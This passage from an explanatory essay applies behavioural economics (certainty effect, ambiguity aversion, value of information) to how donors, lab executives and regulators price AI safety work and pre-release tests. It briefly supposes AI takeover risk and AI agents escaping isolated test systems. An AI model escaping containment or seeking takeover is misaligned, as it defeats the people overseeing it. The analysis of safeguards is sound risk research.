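Multiplying the first two medians makes A worth 4 times as much as C, but the median answer to the direct question is 10, even though each respondent's own answers are consistent. An odd exchange rate in Alexander's results could therefore come from the averaging rather than from what any respondent believed.

His survey also couldn't have revealed a contradiction like Yagudin's. Each respondent compared every good only with the same unit, so any set of answers was coherent. A reader who analysed the responses found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, with similar patterns for outreach and technical research. This suggests that respondents took the questions seriously, but it doesn't show whether one person would give the same ratio twice.

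### A donor's price for safety

An adviser to donors put an explicit price on safety in *my cost effectiveness unit*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The adviser measures all projects by how much they improve the expected value of the future, and the unit of cost-effectiveness is a 1% improvement for $5 billion. For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over, and that a takeover would make the future worthless. Cutting this risk by one percentage point raises the chance of a good future from 60% to 61%, an improvement of 1/60, or 1.67%.

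The post's calculation for AI safety nonprofits assumes that together they improve the future by 2% a year, and that an extra $10 million would add a thousandth to their effect. The $10 million would then buy an improvement of 0.002%. At that rate, $5 billion would buy 1%, so the donation scores one unit. A similar calculation gives 75 units to supporting Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who champions AI safety. Some of the inputs are placeholders, and the adviser keeps the real conversion rates private, so these scores illustrate the method and shouldn't guide anyone's donations.

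At one unit, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point costs 1.67 × $5 billion, or about $8.3 billion. The adviser sees many decent opportunities between 1 and 20 units, or between $8.3 billion and about $420 million per point. The post also quotes an older price from Linch Zhang, a participant in Sempere's first exercise. In 2021 he was comfortable funding projects that reduced existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for about $100 million, which is $10 billion per point.

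These prices are far below those regulators use. Jones calculated that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion across the population of the United States. If a takeover killed everyone, that would be about 4,000 times the price of $8.3 billion. But Jones estimates what safety is worth to the people at risk, while a donor asks what else the same money could achieve. Someone who can reduce risk by a point for $8 billion shouldn't pay $34 trillion for it. A low price from a grantmaker may therefore mean that cheap opportunities are available, and doesn't imply that the grantmaker cares little about the danger.

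The adviser thinks that most people are bad at estimating the inputs, and that their errors would affect the ranking more than real differences between projects would. The post includes a way to check this. If a project's score is the product of four independent inputs, and each input's true value has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate, then a project that scores 2.1 times as high as another has a 75% chance of being better. If that factor were 3 instead of 1.3, the project would have to score about 22 times as high for the same chance. Given how far apart Yagudin's two answers were, a factor of 3 may be more typical of people who haven't practised.

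### Surveys that ask for ratings

Larger surveys have asked how important research is, which is easier to answer than what it is worth. For *Expert Survey*, conducted on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. Fifty-three responded, each rating only areas they knew well. They rated importance by how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. They rated tractability on the same scale, by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get each area's "promise" score.

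Six of the ten most promising areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while theoretical work on machine learning came last. But very few people rated each area. The top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, received an average importance of 5 from three people. If one of them had answered 4, it would have dropped to third.

The question about tractability mentions $10 million, but it doesn't measure willingness to pay. An expert can strongly agree that $10 million would bring progress and still prefer to spend it on something else. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and 52 of the 53 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. The budget in the question also affects the ranking. Protecting access to AI systems got 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which put it in 44th place. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that areas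 like this need larger programs lasting several years, so a funder with $100 million might rank them much higher.

The scale also hides how much better one area is than another. The promise scores run from 4.67 to 21.25, a factor of less than five. A scale from 1 to 5 can't produce a factor above 25. Even Moorhouse's values, which had the narrowest range in Sempere's first exercise, differed by a factor of 126,000. Research areas probably differ less than a forum comment and a scientific classic, but if some are a thousand times as valuable as others, respondents couldn't show it on this scale.

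Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which is closer to the question a funder faces. Shared tools and procedures for responding to incidents rank highest for cost-effectiveness, while the most important priorities tend to need large institutions, governments or deep technical research. A lab or regulator that funded the priorities ranked most important could therefore get less safety for its money.

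The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe, with and without mitigation. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they put 18 of the risks above 10% on current trends, and five above 10% with mitigation. These estimates could help in calculating the value of mitigation, because the study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Lowering the chance of such a loss by one percentage point is therefore worth at least $1 billion on average. Deciding whether to pay for mitigation also requires knowing its cost, a question the study's scenario avoids by describing the mitigations as cost-effective from the start.

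*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflects the views of people closer to decisions, since developers and government representatives contributed along with academics. Its organisers revised the text over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement, so it can't show what any one contributor would give up for the research.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports a 2024 survey of people who had published at top AI venues. They gave their expectations about the pace of AI progress and its effects, which are inputs to a valuation. The previous survey, in 2023, provides some evidence about whether such answers depend on wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it used four differently worded questions about human extinction or similar outcomes, and the median answer was 5% for three of them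 and 10% for the fourth. AI Impacts considers these answers similar, but if the price of safety is proportional to the risk, the fourth wording doubles it. The questions also covered somewhat different events and periods, so the difference isn't necessarily a framing effect.

### The missing executives and regulators

Most of these respondents were researchers, and it is unclear how many could approve a grant or stop a release.

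| Study | Respondents | Control of a budget or a release |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, 15 documents | 6 researchers | No count; Sempere expected them to influence several million dollars of grants |
| Sempere, nine grants | 6 people familiar with AI safety | No count |
| Alexander | 50 blog readers with relevant experience | No count, although he sought grantmakers |
| *my cost effectiveness unit* | 1 adviser to donors | Advises on donations; own control unknown |
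| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 researchers and other experts | Not asked; one person worked mainly for a government |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Unknown |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 published AI researchers | Unknown |

Sempere guesses that funders are as inconsistent as his participants. He may well be right, but grantmakers compare projects more often than most researchers do, and practice could make them more consistent. When Alexander gave more weight to respondents with more experience, the results hardly changed. This is some evidence that experienced people don't assign very different values from everyone else, but it doesn't show whether their answers are more consistent.

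*AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), presents a survey of 111 national security professionals, including current and former civilian officials, military officers and academic experts. Its 70 questions covered subjects such as loss of control and the military use of AI. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives the closing date as July 15, 2026, just before the Hugging Face hack became public, and the hack may have changed some minds. National security officials also have different duties from a regulator who decides whether a company may release a model.

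No known experiment has tested whether lab executives or AI regulators value the same safety work differently when it is described in two ways. A company may have run one on its own managers, but it would have little reason to publish the results. The usual method, giving each description to a separate group, would be hard to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the lung cancer study (18% against 44%), researchers would need about 45 people in each group, and there may not be 90 people in the world who decide on the release of leading AI models. Asking each executive both questions would take fewer people, but an executive who notices the repetition can make the answers match. For now, the belief that framing affects executives and AI regulators is based on experiments with other people.

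## How the promise of certainty changes the answer

In experiments with consumers, students and investors, people often pay more for a cut in risk when it brings the risk to zero. In the release example, where a sound model gains 100 and a flawed one loses 400, an executive who cares only about the average payoff values cutting the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5% at 25, and values cutting it from 5% to zero the same. Someone who pays more for the second cut because it leaves no risk shows the *certainty effect*, the tendency to give extra weight to an outcome because it is certain, or to a risk reduction because it reaches zero.

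### Allais's million and the last bullet

The French economist Maurice Allais demonstrated the effect in 1953 with two choices. In dollars, the first is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and try for the $5 million in the second. If nothing has a utility of zero, these answers imply

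$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1).$$

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides of the first inequality gives 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5), which contradicts the second. In both choices, trying for the $5 million adds one percentage point to the chance of getting nothing. People mind that increase much more when it takes the chance from zero to 1% than from 89% to 90%.

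Professionals do this too. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that could pay $75,000 or nothing. When the sure option also became a gamble, 77% chose the gamble that could pay $75,000. Of all the managers, 53% did both. Among 98 Stanford students who made choices about a football game, 46% showed the same pattern, even though one in ten received real money based on one of their choices.

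The economist Richard Zeckhauser posed a question about danger instead of gain. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but can first pay to have one bullet removed. Would you pay more if the gun held four bullets or if it held one? Removing a bullet lowers the chance of death by one sixth either way. Intuitively, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet.

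Expected utility can favor the opposite order. Suppose money is useless to you once you are dead, and give death a utility of zero. With four bullets, the most you should pay, *x*, leaves you as well off with a 3/6 chance of surviving as you were with a 2/6 chance and all your wealth *W*. With one bullet, the most you should pay, *y*, makes sure survival as good as a 5/6 chance:

$$\tfrac{3}{6}\,u(W-x) = \tfrac{2}{6}\,u(W), \qquad u(W-y) = \tfrac{5}{6}\,u(W).$$

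So paying *x* should leave you with two thirds of your original utility, and paying *y* with five sixths. If utility is proportional to wealth and you own $600,000, you should pay $200,000 to go from four bullets to three, but only $100,000 to go from one to none. The first price is higher because money matters less to someone who will probably die anyway. If you cared just as much about the money after your death, for example because your children would inherit it, the two prices would be equal.

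A company can be in a similar position. An executive who thinks the firm will probably go bankrupt has little reason to save its cash, and could sensibly pay more for a cut in risk from 67% to 50% than for a cut from 17% to zero.

### How much the last few points count

To explain such choices, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight* instead of its probability. This is called probability weighting, and it is part of their prospect theory. For the probability *p* of a loss, the weight is

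$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}, \qquad \delta = 0.69.$$

If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With 0.69, three cuts of the same size count very differently:

| Cut in the chance of a loss | Weight before | Weight after | Fall in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 40% | 0.423 | 0.392 | 0.031 |
| 10% to 5% | 0.170 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| 5% to zero | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |

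In the release example, the second mitigation therefore reduces the weight on the loss almost twice as much as the first. The weights for gains follow a similar curve, with 0.61 in place of 0.69. If the executive applies both curves and otherwise treats every dollar alike, the mitigations are worth about 32 and 65, instead of 25 each. The first row applies to people who think a catastrophe is nearly as likely as not. They may offer only about half as much for a five-point cut as someone who starts from 10%, although the cut prevents just as much expected damage.

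The 0.69 is the median for 25 graduate students, who spent three hours comparing gambles of up to $400 with lists of sure amounts. The pattern is visible in their answers even without the formula. The median student found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for sure, and a 25% chance as bad as losing $23.50. Reducing the risk from 5% to zero was therefore worth $1.60 per percentage point, compared with about 78 cents per point for reducing it from 25% to 5%.

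Applying the formula to very unlikely catastrophes would be risky. It fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. One executive might pay a large premium to remove a 0.1% risk, while another might treat that risk as zero and pay nothing.

### Household products

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, tested the effect on more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers showed each shopper a made-up insecticide that cost $10 or a toilet cleaner that cost $2. They said the product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles, such as 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 skin poisonings. Shoppers then stated how much more they would pay for safer versions.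 The table gives the average value, per bottle, of each successive cut in both kinds of injury.

| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| 5 to zero | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

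In Viscusi and colleagues' model of a rational buyer, each cut is worth less than the one before. The second cut fits that prediction, but the last was worth, on average, four to eleven times as much as the second. In each group, 59–75% of shoppers valued the last cut more than the second and at most 11% valued it less, so a few extreme answers don't explain the average.

The size of the premium is less certain. Respondents priced the complete removal of risks before they priced partial reductions. Someone who has just offered $3.78 for a perfectly safe insecticide may give a low price for a merely safer one because it seems disappointing by comparison. The purchases were also hypothetical.

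Part of the premium may be for a real benefit. Viscusi and colleagues point out that a product with no risk also spares its owner the anxiety and effort of thinking about the risk. Likewise, a lab that had completely removed a danger could stop monitoring for it. To measure the certainty effect alone, an interviewer would have to value those benefits separately.

### Insurance that might not pay

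Probabilistic insurance is a policy with a small chance that the insurer won't pay a valid claim. In *Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997), 86 Stanford students imagined owning a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 chance of burning down each year. The median amount they would pay was $700 a year for full coverage and $500 for a policy with a 1% chance of not paying after a fire.

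A fire and a refused claim would coincide once in 20,000 years, so the flaw costs an average of $6.25 a year. Caution adds little to that figure. Using a standard utility function for a cautious person, Wakker and colleagues found that someone who would pay $700 for full coverage should pay about $693 for the flawed policy. They tried twenty utility functions, some for extremely cautious people, and none justified a discount of more than 1.4%, far below the 29% the students wanted.

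Another 144 students wanted a 30% discount on car insurance, and 75 money managers wanted 25% off insurance for an international investment. Some respondents may have distrusted a company that would offer such a policy, but distrust can't fully explain the discounts if they took the stated 1% seriously. These purchases were hypothetical, but *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (2020) used real money with 181 participants and also found that willingness to pay fell sharply as the risk of non-payment rose.

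Wakker and colleagues also asked 57 MBA students about a policy that would always pay 99% of a claim. On average, this policy pays out as much as one that pays in full 99% of the time and nothing otherwise. The median student would pay 95% of the full price for the policy that always paid, but only 50% for the one that might not pay at all. People seem to mind a small shortfall much less than a small chance of having no protection.

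Most AI safeguards can fail, like the policy that might not pay. Suppose a security team says that isolating its test systems will stop AI agents from escaping, and an executive accepts a seven-week delay to build the isolation. If the team adds that the isolation has a 1% chance of failing, an executive who reacts like the students would accept only five weeks. A team that discloses its safeguard's failure rate may therefore lose out to one that doesn't.

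### A virus question in 2025

Another test uses a question by the economist Richard Thaler about exposure to a rare, fatal virus. Some people state what they would pay for an injection that removes a small risk of death. Others state what they would pay for an equally large reduction that leaves some risk, such as from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A third group states how much they would have to be paid to accept the exposure.

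For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people in the United States versions of this question in a survey of over 500 questions. On average, people would pay more to eliminate the risk than to reduce it by the same amount, and wanted even more money to accept it. The order was the same when they answered again about two weeks later. Because each person saw only one version, the result shows that groups respond to certainty, but not which individuals would contradict themselves.

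Toubia and colleagues collected these answers to build "digital twins", language models that predict what a particular person would say from that person's other answers. The twins reproduced the order of prices in the virus question, but every twin chose the safer lottery in a version of Allais's problem. The real participants were divided and showed the certainty effect. An interviewer who used twins because too few lab executives were available would have missed this effect, at least with the 2025 models.

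### Safe in one domain

People can also respond to certainty that exists only in the description. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, call this the *pseudocertainty effect*. They described a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. Players who got past that stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but had to choose before the game began. Most people chose the $30, although it was certain only for players who got past the first stage. Over the whole game, the options were a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When other people saw them described that way, most preferred the $45.

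A safety test can create the same impression. Suppose the 10% chance of a flaw in the release example consists of a 5% chance that the model helps attackers break into networks and a 5% chance that it helps someone make a biological weapon. Assume that a model never has both flaws and that each would cost 400. One test catches every hacking flaw but no biological ones. Another catches half of each kind. Neither raises false alarms. With either test, the executive avoids half the flawed releases, so each is worth

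$$0.05 \times 400 = 20.$$

After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is 5.3% with either test. But the first test can be described as ruling out hacking, while the second only lowers the overall risk. An executive who considers hacking separately sees that risk fall from 5% to zero, and may offer almost twice as much as one who sees the total risk fall from 10% to about 5%.

An executive can have good reasons to prefer the first test. If it finds no problem, the lab knows what danger remains and might be able to remove it by blocking questions about biology. That option is worth something, but an executive who can't or won't use it has no reason to pay extra for the test.

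Greensboro shoppers without young children valued a smaller reduction in injuries more than a larger one. They would pay $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisonings from the insecticide, or $1.85 to eliminate skin poisonings, either of which prevents 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles. They would pay only $1.37 to cut both kinds from 15 to 5, which prevents 20 injuries. The first two prices imply that this should be worth about $2.60, two thirds of their sum, so a difference in how bad the injuries are can't explain the lower price. This is *zero-risk bias*, a preference for eliminating one risk completely over a larger reduction in total risk. Asking about elimination first may also have exaggerated the bias here.

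Calling an AI model "safe" in one domain can therefore mislead a decision-maker. It leaves out the other domains, where most of the danger may be, and it makes the tested domain sound safer than the test can establish. The imperfect test in the release example left a 1.8% chance of a flaw after a clean result, so a model that passed a hacking test of that kind would still pose some hacking risk. Wakker and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary insurance, which always carries some risk of non-payment that sellers rarely mention.

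### When nobody agrees on the probability

So far the probabilities have mostly been known, but for AI catastrophes they are in dispute. Many people dislike that kind of uncertainty for its own sake. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for gambles with known probabilities over gambles with unknown ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg observed that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on an urn with red and green balls in unknown proportions. If someone prefers the known urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing green, then for the unknown urn

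$$P(\text{red}) < \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{green}) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The two probabilities then add up to less than 1, even though every ball is red or green, so no single set of probabilities fits the person's choices.

The certainty effect can't explain Ellsberg's result, because neither urn offers a sure win, and ambiguity aversion can't explain Allais's, because he stated every probability. Both could be at work in some experiments. The money managers didn't know the chances of different moves in the Dow Jones, so the sure $25,000 may have attracted them because it was certain, because it involved no unknown odds, or both.

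CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness. It compares the problem to rolling a die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. CSET recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a danger and how strong it is against it. A single probability would hide the gap between the two answers.

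Suppose experts put the chance of a flaw anywhere from 1% to 19%, and the executive considers 10% a fair average. Someone who maximises the average payoff would still value halving the risk at 25. An extremely ambiguity-averse executive might instead judge every option by the worst estimate. Releasing is worth 5 at a 19% risk and 52.5 at 9.5%, so this executive would pay up to 47.5 to halve the risk, even though the remaining risk could be as high as 9.5%.

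If the experts disagree about the mitigation instead, ambiguity aversion lowers the amount an executive would pay for it. Suppose everyone accepts the 10% risk, but estimates of how much of it a new filter would remove range from none to all. An executive who goes by the worst estimate would pay nothing for the filter. People also seem to mind vague probabilities less in subjects they know well. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer to bet on their own area of competence than on a matching game of chance with clear odds. A lab executive who feels expert in AI may therefore be less troubled by the dispute than a regulator who doesn't.

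When experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, ambiguity aversion is more relevant than the certainty effect for measures that leave some risk, which includes nearly all AI safety measures. The certainty effect matters when a decision-maker believes that a measure would eliminate the danger whichever expert is right. Such a measure would also make the disagreement irrelevant, so both tendencies would make the decision-maker willing to pay more for it.

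An interviewer can separate the certainty effect from a reaction to ambiguity by first asking about an undisputed 10% risk. If the executive offers more for the cut from 5% to zero than for the cut from 10% to 5%, and the difference isn't due to savings on monitoring or a change in what money is worth to the company, this suggests the certainty effect. The interviewer can then replace the 10% with a range of 1% to 19% and ask again about halving the risk. A different price would suggest a reaction to ambiguity, as long as the executive still takes 10% as the average.

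## How the promise of information changes the answer

Unlike a mitigation, a test is worth something only if its result might change a decision. People often don't value information this way. In experiments, they pay for results they can't use, misjudge how much accuracy matters, lose track of what they would do with the answer, and sometimes prefer not to know it. The participants were mostly students and government officials, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to people who run or regulate AI companies.

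### Paying for a result that changes nothing

In the release example, if the chance of a flaw is only 1%, the executive should release the model even after an alarm, so the test isn't worth even a day's delay. The executive may still want the result, because "it passed the test" is a more comfortable reason to release than "we thought it was probably fine".

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir demonstrated this wish for a reason in 1992. They asked students to imagine they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. More than half of the students told they had passed said they would buy it, as did more than half of those told they had failed. Of the students who didn't know yet, only about a third would buy it right away, while 61% would pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until they had their result. Tversky and Shafir explained that students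 who pass can go to celebrate and students who fail can go to recover, but students who don't know their result have neither reason. Each student saw only one version, though. Some may have wanted to go only if they passed, and for them it was useful to keep the offer open.

Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, avoided this problem by asking the same people what they would do after each possible result. Their 207 participants, mostly students at the University of Arkansas, would lose $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black. They knew the chance of this, which ranged from 10% to 50%, and could pay $5 for full protection. Before deciding, they could buy a hint about the color from a "gremlin" picked at random from a group. Some gremlins told the truth, while others always said "black" or always said "white". In 295 of 1,242 choices, participants offered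 money for a hint that could not change what they did.

Ugarov and colleagues doubt that hope or anxiety explains much of this, because participants learned the outcome immediately after deciding. People may also pay to feel surer of a choice they have already made. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, which Ugarov and colleagues cite, people paid to learn how likely their choice was to be right, even though the answer couldn't affect the choice.

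Useless information can also do damage once people have it. In 1998 Anthony Bastardi and Shafir asked students to act as loan officers and judge an applicant with an unpaid debt. Most of those who learned at the start that the debt was $5,000 rejected the application. Others first heard that it was either $5,000 or $25,000, and could wait to find out which. When it turned out to be $5,000, most of them approved. Waiting for the fact seems to have made it more important to them. An executive who delayed a release to get a test result might likewise feel that an alarm has to count for something, and withhold a model whose chance of a flaw has only risen from 1% to 8%. Doing this after every alarm costs

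$$0.099 \times 100 - 0.0085 \times 400 = 6.5$$

on average, because it blocks many more sound models than flawed ones. The test was worth nothing to an executive who would have ignored the alarm, and it is worth −6.5 to this one.

Some prices that look like mistakes are reasonable. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) describes Radner and Stiglitz's observation that a small amount of information is almost always worth nothing, because a weak signal doesn't change choices. But it can become worth buying if more information will follow. Suppose a second, free test will be just as accurate as the first, with independent errors. If both tests raised an alarm, the chance of a flaw would rise from 1% to 42%, and the executive would withhold. The first test is now worth about 1.9, although neither test is worth anything alone.

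Another explanation is that people don't trust their own beliefs. In *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Çelen, Geng and Li (2020) had participants guess which of two urns a ball came from. Suppose three quarters of the balls in the first urn are black and three quarters in the second are white. After one black ball, the first urn is 75% likely. Another black ball would confirm the guess, and a white one would only make the urns equally likely, so a second ball can't improve the guess. Participants still offered a clearly positive price to see it. Çelen and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs contain random errors, which a second ball helps to correct. They also warn that people may have overbid because they misunderstood the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. An executive who pays for a test when the stated risk is 1% may doubt that figure.

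### Misses and false alarms

A test can miss a flawed model or raise a false alarm on a sound one, and which error matters more depends on the prior. For example, test A might never raise a false alarm but miss 25% of flawed models, while test B might never miss a flaw but raise a false alarm on 25% of sound models.

| Chance of a flaw | Test A is worth | Test B is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0 |
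| 10% | 30 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 60 | 60 |
| 30% | 40 | 52.5 |

When flaws are rare, sound models far outnumber flawed ones, so a test has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw. If 5% of models are flawed, most of test B's alarms are false and the executive would ignore them. Someone who thinks of both tests as "25% unreliable" will value them equally, which is correct only if 20% of models are flawed.

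Many of the Arkansas participants seem to have thought this way. When the chance of a black ball was 10%, a hint that missed a third of black balls was worth $1, while a hint that gave a false warning about a third of the other balls was worth nothing. But whatever the chance of a black ball, participants lowered the price they would pay by about the same amount for either kind of error. When black balls were rare (10% or 20%), they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints that gave false warnings but never missed a black ball. When asked to explain their choices about protection, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. Differences in caution explain part of the pattern in prices, and people who were better at calculating probabilities did not price the hints better.

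*Belief updating and the demand for information* (Ambuehl and Li, 2018) also found that people's valuations respond too little to the quality of information, so they undervalue very good signals. Participants also disproportionately preferred signals that might give certainty. In the release example at a 10% prior, raising the share of flaws the test catches from 85% to 90% and raising it from 95% to 100% are each worth 2. An executive like Ambuehl and Li's participants would pay too little for the first improvement and might pay too much for the second. This resembles the certainty effect for risk reductions, but Ambuehl and Li trace it mainly to how people revise their beliefs.

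Ugarov and colleagues found no such premium. Their participants paid an average of 26 cents less for perfectly reliable hints than the hints were worth, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, they most overvalued hints with both kinds of error, by 42 cents, even though those hints never make anyone certain.

The designs suggest an explanation. Ambuehl and Li used a prediction game in which participants guessed the true state, and only a signal could make them certain of being right. In the Arkansas study, anyone could be certain of avoiding the loss by paying $5 for protection, so they had less reason to pay extra for a signal that brings certainty. An executive who can always withhold the model is in a similar position.

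The other explanation is that the Arkansas participants often failed to recognize certainty when they had it, and people won't pay a premium for certainty they don't notice. If a group contains only honest gremlins and gremlins that always say "black", then a gremlin that says "white" must be honest, so the ball must be white. Yet after this hint, participants put the chance of a black ball at 21% on average, and 28% of them paid for protection, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. Neither study tests these explanations. Testing them would require running both games with the same participants and the same hints.

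If the second explanation is right, how a lab describes a test could create or remove the premium. An executive who reads only that test B is "wrong on 25% of sound models" may not realize that a clean result proves the model sound. If the safety team points this out, the executive may offer more for the test, even though it hasn't changed.

### Working through both results

To price a test, the executive has to imagine each result, decide what to do after it, and compare that with what would have happened otherwise. This is *contingent reasoning*. At a prior of 10%, the imperfect test in the release example has two branches:

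| Result | Chance | Without the test | With the test | Average gain in this branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17.5% | Release, losing 143 on average | Withhold | 143 |
| Clean | 82.5% | Release | Release | 0 |

The test is therefore worth 17.5% × 143 = 25, all of it from a result that occurs about one time in six. An executive who expects the model to pass may think only about the clean result and conclude that the test wastes three weeks. One who imagines the test catching a disaster may think of the 400 saved and forget that about half of the alarms are false.

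People find this kind of reasoning hard even when they can make sensible decisions after seeing a result. Ugarov and colleagues cite a study by Aina, Amelio and Brütt in which people's beliefs were more biased when they stated in advance what they would believe after each signal than when they reported their beliefs after seeing it. They also cite an experiment by Xu in which many participants chose a signal that couldn't help them over one that could. So an executive who misjudges a test's value might still use its result well.

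*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) offers a way to detect such confusion from people's bets. Suppose one policy pays out if the model has a flaw, and another pays the same amount if the model has a flaw or has a flaw that the test misses. Both pay out in exactly the same cases, since a missed flaw is still a flaw. An executive who would pay more for the second policy doesn't see this, and is probably counting some flaws twice when valuing the test. In the paper's formal model, learning a fact that rules out some possibilities always improves contingent reasoning. People can also correct themselves without learning new facts, by realizing that one statement implies another.

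Another model explains how someone might turn down a free test that would help them in every case. In Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, a cautious person switches to a new option only if its worst case is better than the best case of what they already planned to do. Suppose the executive plans to release the model untested and believes that the chance of a flaw is somewhere between 5% and 15%. The average payoffs are:

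| Chance of a flaw | Release untested | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 82.5 |
| 15% | 25 | 67.5 |

Testing is better throughout the range. But its worst payoff, 67.5, is lower than the 75 that the executive could get without it, so the executive in this example refuses the test. The executive mistakenly compares testing a riskier model with releasing a safer one, when the model's risk is the same whether or not it is tested. Echenique and colleagues cite experiments on voting, auctions and matching in which people failed to choose an option that was at least as good in every case. These experiments are evidence that people reason badly about contingencies, but they don't show that lab executives use this rule.

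### Preferring not to know

People sometimes avoid information because they dread it. In a model by Maier and König, people may avoid information when they lack confidence but seek it otherwise. If executives behaved like this, they would tend to want tests most when the tests were worth least. A confident executive facing a 1% chance of a flaw would welcome a test worth nothing, while a worried one facing a 40% chance might avoid a test worth 30.

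A company can also have a calculated reason not to know. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1% and a law requires companies to withhold any model that raises an alarm. The company would have released the model despite the alarm, so the test costs it an average of 6.5, just as it did for the executive who overreacted. It should be willing to pay up to that much to avoid the test. Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that the company would bear only a tenth of the damage from a flaw. For the public, which bears the rest and also counts the company's gains, the test is worth

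$$0.0085 \times 4{,}000 - 0.099 \times 100 \approx 24.$$

The company's refusal is coherent, but it leaves people worse off overall. A court could create the same incentive to refuse by awarding higher damages against companies that released a model after an alarm.

Such a law would not discourage testing at a 10% chance of a flaw, because the company would withhold after an alarm anyway and the test would still be worth 25 to it. So a company's legal reasons for avoiding a test are strongest when it is confident enough to ignore an alarm. By contrast, people in Maier and König's model avoid information when they lack confidence. An interviewer could also ask whether the executive would want the result if no court or regulator could see it. An executive who says yes probably has legal reasons for refusing the test. A no is harder to interpret, because the executive might dread the result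 or worry that employees would leak it.

### How officials respond to evidence

Government officials resemble AI regulators more than students do, and some of the best evidence about officials concerns how they learn from studies. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated how likely a development program was to have various effects, saw results from new studies, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied both the effects reported and their confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is.

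Someone who updates correctly should move a fraction *k* of the way from their old estimate to the new result, where

$$k = \frac{v_0^2}{v_0^2 + v_1^2}.$$

Here *v*₀ is the standard deviation of the person's uncertainty, and *v*₁ is that of the study's error. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrollment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 5 points. If the study's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the official should move halfway, to 4. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the official should move only a fifth of the way, to 3.4. An official who ignores precision might move to 3.7 in both cases.

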